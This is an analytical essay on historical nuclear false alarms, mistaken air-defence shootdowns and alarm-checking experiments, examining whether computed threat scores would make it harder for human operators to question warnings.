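A second route for the data exposed the alarm as false. As Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report, the satellites and some of the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles fed the other command centres directly as well as through NORAD. Within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally and showed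 no sign of them.

Brown wrote that a conference of senior officers judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment, and says the test data ran for three minutes. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

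Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that officers had seen no need for the conference that would have included the president. Later accounts are more dramatic. Wright writes that bomber crews went to their aircraft, and Smith, an Air Force public affairs writer, writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that commanders notified the president. Brown is the better witness, at least on whether the president was notified, because Carter would have known if anyone had called him.

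According to the National Security Archive, software for testing NORAD's 427M computers somehow reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, is therefore too simple. The officers on duty had rejected the warning within minutes.

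### Would an AI have believed the test?

Brown's memo shows that officers used sensor data to recognise the 1979 warning as false. The data from the training tape had entered the system between the sensors and the display, and the sensors themselves still showed no sign of an attack. This contradicts the assumption behind Lin's claim that an AI would almost certainly have reported an attack. Lin assumes that a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data of a real attack, so only someone who looks outside those data can recognise it as false.

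Whether an AI would have made the mistake therefore depends on where it got its data. Smith writes that the simulation contained hundreds of artificial messages from both radars and satellites. If an AI had read only those messages, it would have found that the two kinds of sensor agreed, and Lin would be right. But an AI connected directly to the sensors would have received no data showing an attack.

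An AI that received both the direct feed and the processed feed would have had contradictory data. An engineer could write a rule that raises an error whenever the two feeds differ. It is harder to predict how a learned classifier would respond, unless its developers had included such faults in the training examples. So "almost certainly" is too strong without knowing the design. Lin's warning applies to a design in which the AI gets its data downstream of the fault and the officers no longer see the direct feeds.

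A lesser-known incident, on 6 March 1980, comes closer to what Lin has in mind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and a satellite ground station transmitted test data as real. Because the false data came from the satellite's own station, checking the direct satellite feed might not have exposed them. The same report describes a similar error the day before, when the computer at a new radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one and sent it to NORAD.

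The organisers of the 6 March test had briefed all participants 72 hours earlier, switched on warning lights at NORAD and kept a telephone conference open to every user. Everyone concerned learned of the error immediately. An AI that nobody had told about the test would have lacked this outside knowledge, although the lack of radar detections would still have been evidence against an attack.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

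NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centres to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so the numbers on the screens did not come from any measurement, real or simulated.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructs the false alarm of 3 June 1980 from documents that disagree on several details. At about 2:25 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC had ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute after that, and the display went blank, but then it showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. At 2:37, the Pentagon's screen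 showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command centre had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and different centres were seeing different numbers. Only the first reason required access to sensor data.

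Their disbelief did not end the alert. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a conference at 2:39. At 2:49, when everyone already thought the data were false, the officer raised it to a more senior level, a "threat assessment conference". Hart and Goldwater describe the escalation as a way to close the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous. The higher conference triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false number appeared.

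Three days later the error returned while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. SAC again sent crews to start their engines, and took 17 minutes to stand down. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, noted that the alarm had at least not reached the level of a threat assessment conference.

SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews upon any indication of an attack. After June, the instructions required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors. SAC already had a separate display of the sensor data, but the old procedure did not require the officer to check it before acting. Even with a better display, a person can doubt a warning and still carry out the steps the procedure requires.

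Podvig imagines the same night with a sophisticated AI assessment in place of the random numbers. He suspects that a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system produced its assessment. But nobody at NORAD knew where the numbers came from in 1980 either, and its staff could not see what their own computers were transmitting until engineers later added a display. They could still reject the numbers by checking the sensors. The same check would work against an AI's assessment, provided that the sensor data remained visible and did not look alarming too.

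The faulty chip still does not fully explain the false alarms. It reportedly inserted 2s into the missile counts, but in a brief earlier incident on 28 May, displays at one command centre had shown 9,000 missiles, and on 6 June the Pentagon's screen showed six. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

Officials also disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because bomber crews who have started their engines still need many more orders before they attack.

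Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had no display when he received one of these false alarms by telephone. According to Robert Gates's memoir, a military assistant woke him at 3 a.m. to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say that there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, the assistant called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and its date is uncertain. The National Security Archive placed it in November 1979, as does IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), but the version of that article by Kimball (2019) on the Arms Control Association's site gives 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because that alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. and the figure of 2,200 appears to have come from the faulty chip.

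Brzezinski had only a number from someone he trusted, and by his own account he was ready to recommend retaliation. He asked for confirmation, and a second source of evidence changed his mind. The officers at the command centres, who could see that the sensors had detected nothing, had already dismissed the same warning.

### What Petrov saw in September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, signalled the launch of an American intercontinental missile and then of four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had reached a satellite at an angle its designers had not allowed for. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, reported the alert as a false alarm.

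The incident became public only in the 1990s, after the retired general Yuri Votintsev disclosed it, and nearly everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own later interviews. He remembered a siren and a large red panel with the word "launch". He told the BBC in 2013 that the system had rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and that after the later detections the message had changed from a launch to a missile strike. Petrov is the standard example of an officer who could question a sensor display, but if his memory was accurate thirty years later, the false alarm he questioned was a computed verdict that the system had rated as highly reliable.

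Petrov's most frequent explanation for doubting the alert was the number of missiles. He had learned to expect a massive first strike, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five. He also distrusted the new system, and in the BBC interview he added that the alert had been suspiciously strong and clear. A detection had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions. The high rating made him more suspicious because he was an engineer who knew the system well, whereas an outsider would have taken it as a sign that the alert was reliable.

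Petrov also had some less processed evidence. A separate group of observers watched the satellite's picture directly, and he recalled that they had seen no missile. The BBC's English account calls them satellite radar operators, possibly because of translation. Their report did not settle the question, because under the rules the decision was to rest on the computer's output. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to an operator checking an alarm against the raw data from the suspect sensor.

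Accounts of the incident often add, correctly, that the ground radars had detected nothing. But David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for the Washington Post in 1999, reported that Petrov decided about five minutes after the alarm. Missiles from the United States would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon, so the lack of a detection was very weak evidence that the alarm was false. Petrov remembered waiting more than twenty minutes before he could be sure.

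Petrov was less certain than he is usually portrayed. He spoke of a funny feeling in his gut, and later said the odds had seemed about fifty-fifty. Years after a successful decision, people tend to remember their reasons as clearer than they were, and no Soviet record from that night is available to check his memory against. Podvig remarks that the story of the five missiles is more complicated than it sounds. The final decision also wasn't Petrov's. If he had reported differently, his superiors could still have doubted the report.

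### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the aurora. Russian radar detected the rocket, but people misidentified it. Its track resembled that of a missile from an American submarine to the radar crew.

Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message that would have prevented the alarm had not reached the crew. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who told reporters the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

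The Russian alert lasted about eight minutes. The usual account is that continued tracking showed the rocket flying north, away from Russian territory, and that the warning system found no other launches. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen after 24 minutes, as planned. No detailed Russian record is public, so it is hard to say how seriously the people involved took the threat, or whether Yeltsin's remark made the alarm sound graver than it was.

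Petrov's rule about small numbers does not fit this case well. A small number of missiles made an attack look implausible in 1983, but in 1995 Russian officers had reason to fear even one, since an enemy could explode it high above the atmosphere to blind the radars before a larger attack. The direction of flight was more useful, and officers could follow it only because they had a track that became more precise with time.

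### What a fused score would have removed

| Alarm | On the screen | Source of doubt | Would a fused score have removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Computed threat level | Outside knowledge: Khrushchev was in New York | No |
| NORAD, 1979 | Missile counts from test data | Second sensor: satellites and radars were silent; low political tension | The silence, yes, unless direct feeds remained; the politics, no |
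| NORAD, June 1980 | Missile counts from a faulty chip | Raw feed: direct sensor data were silent; implausible pattern; different numbers at different centres | The feed and much of the pattern, yes; differences between centres, not necessarily |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | "Launch", rated highly reliable | Implausible pattern: five missiles; observers saw nothing; distrust of a new system | The count and the observers' view, yes; the distrust, no |
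| Russia, 1995 | Radar track of one rocket | Pattern: flight away from Russia; no other launches | Yes, unless the display kept the track |

Operators shown only a score could still know where Khrushchev was and distrust new equipment. But the score could hide the number of missiles, their direction of flight and the fact that a second sensor had detected nothing, and at least one of these mattered in every case after 1960. A display could show all three beside the score. None of the five alarms involved a learned model, so they are evidence about what a display leaves out, but provide almost no evidence about whether a neural network is harder to question than a coded rule.

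The false alarms also give little support to the idea that operators catch errors by studying a suspicious blip and seeing that it is not a missile. In 1979 and 1980, the officers did not need to interpret any signal, because the sensors had detected nothing. A line reading "satellite: no launch; radar: no launch" would have served them as well as a full sensor display, as long as it did not pass through the computer at fault.

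### Only the caught alarms are on record

NORAD routinely second-guessed its warning systems successfully. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, about seven a day, on infrared signals that were not threatening launches or on changes to the sensors. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference. Two were the false attack warnings of November 1979 and June 1980. The other two began with real objects: a rocket body falling out of orbit, which a radar reported as a missile launch, and a Soviet training launch whose range of possible impact points included part of North America.

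Historians write about the few false alarms that went furthest. No government has launched nuclear weapons because of a false warning, so people eventually rejected every false alarm available for study, including these. This would be true whether operators were very good at rejecting false alarms or just lucky.

Suppose that officers with one kind of display would catch 99% of dangerous false alarms, and officers with another kind 90%. The chance of catching five out of five is 95% with the better display and 59% with the worse one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. The ratio is even lower if a missed alarm might have led to a war that left no one to record it. If only caught alarms can enter the record, five out of five is certain with either display, and the ratio is 1.

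Secrecy distorts the record further. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers, though its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. These false messages are the errors most like a software fault in an AI system, and nobody can say how quickly people noticed them.

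Wright points out that the officers were also sceptical from the start because tension between Washington and Moscow was low in November 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the next month. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same false alerts could have had worse results during a crisis or Soviet missile tests.

These cases also cannot show whether the same officers would have accepted a true warning, because none involved a real attack. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who had dealt well with false data could also have dealt with a real attack that began with false data.

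The precautions people took before rejecting an alarm are more informative than the final outcomes. Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines twice in four days because a faulty chip generated false warnings, and the second time its staff had good reason to expect the fault. Air defence has a fuller record of failure, because crews have fired at aircraft they had misidentified and investigators have reconstructed what was on their screens.

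## Aircraft shot down by mistake

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020. None of these systems used a learned classifier, but the accidents show three kinds of error that can occur between a sensor and a decision. The Vincennes's screens showed accurate measurements, but its crew misreported them. The Patriot crews trusted a label that software had computed from coded rules. The Iranian missile unit relied on a measurement that was wrong.

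### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links a radar to computers, displays and weapons, recorded its data on tape. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those tapes with what the crew remembered.

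According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Its transponder, a radio that answers queries with a code, sent only the code 6760 in Mode III. Any aircraft can use Mode III, whereas Mode II is military.

About three minutes into the flight, an operator announced a Mode II code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably read a real reply but matched it to the wrong aircraft. His panel queried aircraft in an area that he had to move by hand, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, and that atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship.

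The tactical information coordinator queried the airliner again and got only a Mode III response, but another crew member still put the label "F-14" beside its symbol on the large screens in the ship's combat centre. Nobody could tell from the label that it was based on a momentary reading from one panel.

The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its live altitude. For that, an officer had to find a number among about ten other items on a small console readout. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, the officer also had to remember an earlier altitude and compare the two.

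When the airliner was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, the coordinator began to report that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. But the altitude in the system rose from about 11,000 feet to 12,370 over that distance. The ship's senior air-warfare officer passed the report to Captain Rogers without checking the readout on his own console. The officer later testified that data to him "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

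Navy medical specialists thought stress had led the coordinator to fit the data to what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator had confused altitude with range, which was decreasing as the airliner approached. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was already falling.

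Some people were able to doubt the label because they could see the measurements. One officer on the Vincennes saw the aircraft slowly rising and told Captain Rogers that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members recalled judging it to be a routine airliner after reading its altitude and Mode III code. The captain of the Sides judged it no threat, though partly because it would not pass close to his ship.

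On the Vincennes, information from sources other than the displays made the mistake more likely. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The operator who announced the Mode II code had checked the airline schedule when the aircraft first appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

The three senior officers who signed parts of the report disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that report was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, had not answered any warning and was low enough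 to attack. If Crowe was right, a crew that read every number correctly might still have fired.

Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending". Software would compute Crowe's label by comparing successive altitudes, and would display only the conclusion. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays when the findings came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy later ran experiments to test new designs.

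### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the Aegis system on the Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

The official report does not support this. Crowe wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and that people still had to make that judgment. The aircraft's initial designation was "unknown, assumed enemy", and the crew later labelled it "F-14". Aegis held data that fitted an airliner, a steady climb and a Mode III code, but it did not identify the aircraft's type, so the crew had no machine identification to reject. The accident is better evidence that people can misread or ignore measurements than that they distrust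 algorithms.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its task in the 2003 Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles, but batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

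Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. Its transponder had a fault, most likely in the power supply, that the airmen did not know about.

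The battery's crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them. MIT Technology Review explained that icons on the screen at a Patriot control station display "the computers' conclusions". Such an icon does not show which criteria an object has met, or how many harmless objects would also meet them. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and received no reply. A crew member who took the lack of a reply as further confirmation would have been counting the same evidence twice, because the software's criteria already included it.

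According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the accidents at the Army's request, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may measure different intervals, but neither source explains its figure. The difference matters because the inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

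The crew also had few other sources of information to check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track, which the system labelled a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed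 a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The officer either did not know that the order would lead to a launch or had forgotten. An explanation of why the system labelled the track a missile would not have revealed that it would fire once a launcher was ready.

### Rules that the crew could not see

The Patriot accidents show that coded rules can be as opaque to their users as a neural network. Engineers wrote the criteria and could read them, but the crew saw only the resulting symbol. The crew's screen would have looked much the same if a learned classifier had replaced the rules.

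The crews did not know how often the software made mistakes either. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that operator training never covered this. Users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The culture favoured "trusting the system without question", and Hawley identified automation bias. Ding (2024), in the Texas National Security Review, attributes the malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors.

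Crews were also out of practice at judging aircraft for themselves. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills for tracking other air traffic decline. The British inquiry likewise found that training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

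Coded rules did make the error easier to diagnose and correct after the accident. Investigators could see that the Tornado had met the criteria and that the criteria were too broad, and they could recommend narrower ones. With a neural network, they would have had to infer the cause by testing the network on similar flights, and then retrain it.

A review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and its displays as a poor match for the conditions. The design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles.

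With so few real missiles, even a very reliable missile label will often be wrong. American batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but they carried out only 11 engagements, so 18% of their engagements were errors. If the software recognised all nine missiles and crews acted on every missile label, the label had a likelihood ratio of roughly 20,000 and was still wrong almost one time in five, an error rate that crews trained to trust it had no reason to expect.

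The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agreed but thought operators would also need much more expertise, since someone who has learned only drills has little basis for overruling a computer. When the Army later tested upgraded Patriot software, Hawley reported that errors similar to those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent".

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

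On 8 January 2020 Iran's air defences were on alert, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. A surface-to-air missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

Iranian investigators blamed a misaligned radar. According to their *Factual Report- PS752 Accident investigation*, published that July, the error added 107 degrees to the direction of every target the operator saw. He detected a target at a bearing of 250 degrees, roughly west-south-west, on a course of 52 degrees, roughly north-east. Subtracting the error puts the aircraft south-east of the unit, flying north-west. An airliner that had just left Tehran's main airport therefore appeared to be arriving from another direction.

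The operator tried to contact a coordination centre but got no reply. He fired 45 seconds after detecting the target. According to the Iranian report, as quoted by OPSGROUP (an association of aircraft operators and crews), the rules did not allow him to fire without an order. *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (AeroInside, 2021) quotes the final report, which attributes the crash to the launch of two missiles.

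The misalignment does not fully explain the mistake. It rotated the whole picture but did not change any target's distance, speed or altitude, which can all help distinguish an airliner from a missile. It also affected other flights. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, noted that four flights had left the airport after the unit moved to the position where the error arose, and that it was unclear why the unit singled out Flight 752.

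A Canadian government team argued in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that so large a misalignment (105 degrees by its account) should have been obvious to the unit's commanders, who had very likely been in contact with the unit about the earlier departures. The chapter *Command and Control Failures* adds that the military coordination centre had flight information for Flight 752, but that Iran had given no evidence of whether anyone passed it to the unit. Canada had lost many citizens and residents in the crash and depended on Iran for much of the evidence, so the team's reconstruction of what commanders knew is partly inference, but the Iranian account doesn't establish what they knew either.

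The operator could have found the error only by comparing the direction on his screen with another source, such as a flight schedule, a civilian radar or the known path of an earlier departure. A learned classifier that used the same bearings would have inherited the error. If it had shown only a threat score, the operator would not have seen the odd direction that might have prompted a question.

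### Crews that held their fire

These accidents only weakly support the idea that people question a sensor display more readily than a computed label. A glance at a readout would have shown the Vincennes crew that the aircraft was not descending, while the Patriot crew could not tell from the symbol how broad its criteria were. But the senior air-warfare officer on the Vincennes did not look at the readout, and the Patriot crew might have avoided the error by waiting. The crews also differed in training, workload and contact with headquarters, so comparing the accidents cannot isolate the effect of the display.

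Accident reports have the opposite bias to the record of nuclear false alarms. An inquiry begins after a crew has fired, so it cannot establish how often other crews rightly overruled their systems. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, but they could have seen only two false labels and accepted both, or accepted two and rejected a hundred. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody seems to have published a count.

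Crews may also have overruled correct warnings. An inquiry into a mistaken shooting does not cover those cases, but a display that encourages doubt could make them more common. To measure both kinds of error, researchers have to show people true and false warnings in known proportions and vary only the display.

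## Experiments on raw data, labels and recommendations

Four experiments at a German university come close to that design. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) asked 256 students to help run a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that was often wrong. One group had only the alarm. The others could also open the data behind it, but this took time they needed for other work.

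### An alarm with nothing to check

About six containers a minute arrived at a control station, and each stayed for five seconds. A red light meant the control system had classified the contents as faulty, and a green light meant it had classified them as sound. Students could send each container back for rework or let it pass. Between containers, they did subtractions to order supplies. A correct decision earned two points, and a mistake lost two, whether it was reworking a sound container or passing a faulty one. Part of the students' pay depended on their points.

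The red light came on for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. Manzey and colleagues kept that ratio fixed and varied the share of containers that were faulty. As a result, the red light was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the student's group. The students practised on 100 containers and then saw the exact figures, so they knew how far they could trust the light.

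In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm, so the red light was as opaque to them as any AI score. They followed almost every alarm when the light was right 70% or 90% of the time, but when it was right 10% of the time, they followed only about 16% of alarms by the second half of the experiment. If opacity alone led people to defer, they should have followed the light whatever its record.

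The students rejected alarms without any way to tell which were false. Someone who ignores 84% of alarms at random also ignores about 84% of the real ones. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them and three followed more than 90%. The other 16 followed some and ignored others, as though they could guess which were real. Among these 16, the students whose alarms were right 30% of the time followed 47% of them on average. At that rate, about 51% of their decisions would be right, compared with 70% if they had ignored every alarm.

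This qualifies the argument that people accept a computer's warning when they have nothing to compare it with. They did so when the computer had a good record, but when it had a bad one, they dismissed real alarms along with the false ones.

### What checking changed

For the second experiment, with 80 new students, the researchers added a button that opened a heat image of the container. The image always correctly showed whether the contents were faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not order supplies.

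Checking was the most common response to an alarm in every group except the one whose alarms were right 90% of the time. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, no student ignored 90% of them. As the table shows, the students with the worst alarms made the best decisions. The second column gives the score for following every alarm or ignoring every alarm, whichever was higher. The last column comes from the fourth experiment, in which students had an additional task.

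| Alarms that were real | Right decisions without checking, at best | Right decisions with checking available | Most common response | Most common response with an extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | 70% | 95% | Check | Check |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | Check | Follow |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | Follow | Follow |

In the bottom row, access to perfect data did not improve students' decisions. Following every alarm would have produced 90% right decisions and checking every alarm 100%, so a score of 87% suggests that students let some alarms lapse. Only about five of the 16 students followed nearly every alarm without checking the data. The others did so for between 23% and 82% of their alarms and checked some of the rest. Patriot's missile label in Iraq was right about four times in five, which places it between the two bottom rows. Students in both of those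 groups usually believed their alarms without checking when they were busy.

Checking also left students less time for their other task, completing supply orders. In the three groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, students completed about 61 orders, 19% fewer than the 75 in the first experiment. They spent most of the lost time checking alarms that turned out to be false.

*Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity and Alarm System Reliability Information* describes a similar benefit among 100 undergraduates who answered alarms while doing a tracking task. Those given information on each alarm's validity as it sounded responded less often but more appropriately. Other participants received information beforehand about the alarm system's general reliability, which made them respond more often. An operator deciding about one alarm needs evidence about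 that alarm, which a reliability figure for the whole system does not provide.

Manzey and colleagues had expected students to check most often when the alarm was right half the time, because it is least informative then. An alarm that is right 10% of the time leaves as little doubt as one that is right 90% of the time. But students checked nearly all the alarms that were probably false and accepted many that were probably true. They would take a 10% risk of reworking a sound container but not a 10% risk of passing a faulty one, even though they lost two points for either mistake. The researchers suggest that people may feel worse about ignoring a real alarm than about acting on a false one.

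In nuclear warning, the same tendency would make officers more willing to believe a false alarm than to dismiss a real attack. It may not carry over, since officers know that believing a false alarm could start a war. People's sense of the stakes does affect how much they check. Wiczorek and Meyer found in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* that a system prone to false alarms led people to re-check more often when the risk seemed high, both after alarms and after silence. A classifier that removed most false alarms might therefore also make people check less.

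### Effort, workload and deadlines

The third experiment made checking harder by requiring its 60 students to inspect two readings instead of one, which raised the time per check from eight seconds to about 14. They checked slightly less, but the pattern across the groups stayed the same, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Adding a second task changed students' behaviour more than making each check slower. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students could check an alarm as quickly as in the second, but also had to change the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order. Students whose alarms were right 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and students whose alarms were right 70% of the time usually followed them without checking. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in behaviour a change accounts for once other factors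 are set aside, was 0.03 for the longer check and 0.13 for the added task. People seem to stop checking more because they are busy than because each check is slow.

Students also checked green lights, which meant that the system had found nothing wrong. In the second experiment, when the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, students went from checking none of them to checking about 40%. With the extra task, the same fall led them to check only about 9%. This matters for software that discards tracks it classifies as false, because an operator would have to look for a missile that the system had not reported, and a busy operator is unlikely to do so even if the raw data are a click away.

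None of these experiments limited how long a check could take. A student had five seconds to respond to an alarm, but could take as long as necessary once the image was open. A warning officer has to finish checking while a missile may be approaching. The experiments measure how willing people are to check when doing so takes them away from other work, and probably overstate how much people would learn from checking in a real emergency.

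Manzey and colleagues also give advice for alarms that nobody can check. If such an alarm is right more than half the time, they see no real need for a person in the loop, since people follow it anyway. If it is usually wrong but a miss would be disastrous, operators should be required to respond every time. That is sensible when the response is to leave a building or climb away from another aircraft. Under such a requirement, Strategic Air Command crews started their engines twice in June 1980 because of a faulty chip. When the response cannot be undone, it is better to make sure that someone can check the alarm.

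### Pilots, ice and wrong advice

The students needed little skill to read the heat image, and it was never wrong. Pilots who suspect ice on their aircraft have poorer raw evidence. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a project to build a warning system that would use neural networks to detect icing from many sensors. They first surveyed airline pilots, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they relied mainly on looking for ice. But a pilot cannot see the tail from the cockpit, and at night may not see the wings either. Many also misunderstood how icing works, so some lacked the knowledge to interpret what they saw.

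The project's psychologists then tested two ways of presenting the system's output. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The location matters because the usual recovery from a wing stall can make a tail stall worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a "status display" that showed where the ice was, and nine had a "command display" that told them how to respond. The aid was right 70% of the time.

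Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with correct information and 89% with wrong information. Bragg and colleagues do not break these figures down by display. At 70% reliability, the average stall rate would be about 39%, so the pilots would have been better off with no aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided rate. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it assumes that the stall rates with correct and wrong information would stay the same as the aid improved, although pilots might well trust a better aid more.

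The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe and controls that real icing causes. Pilots with a wrong display therefore felt the same physical warning signs as pilots with no display, yet they stalled almost three times as often. This is strong evidence that people who have raw data beside a wrong label will not necessarily use the data to correct it. The signs may have been too ambiguous for pilots to trust them over a clear message, or pilots may have had too little time to interpret them.

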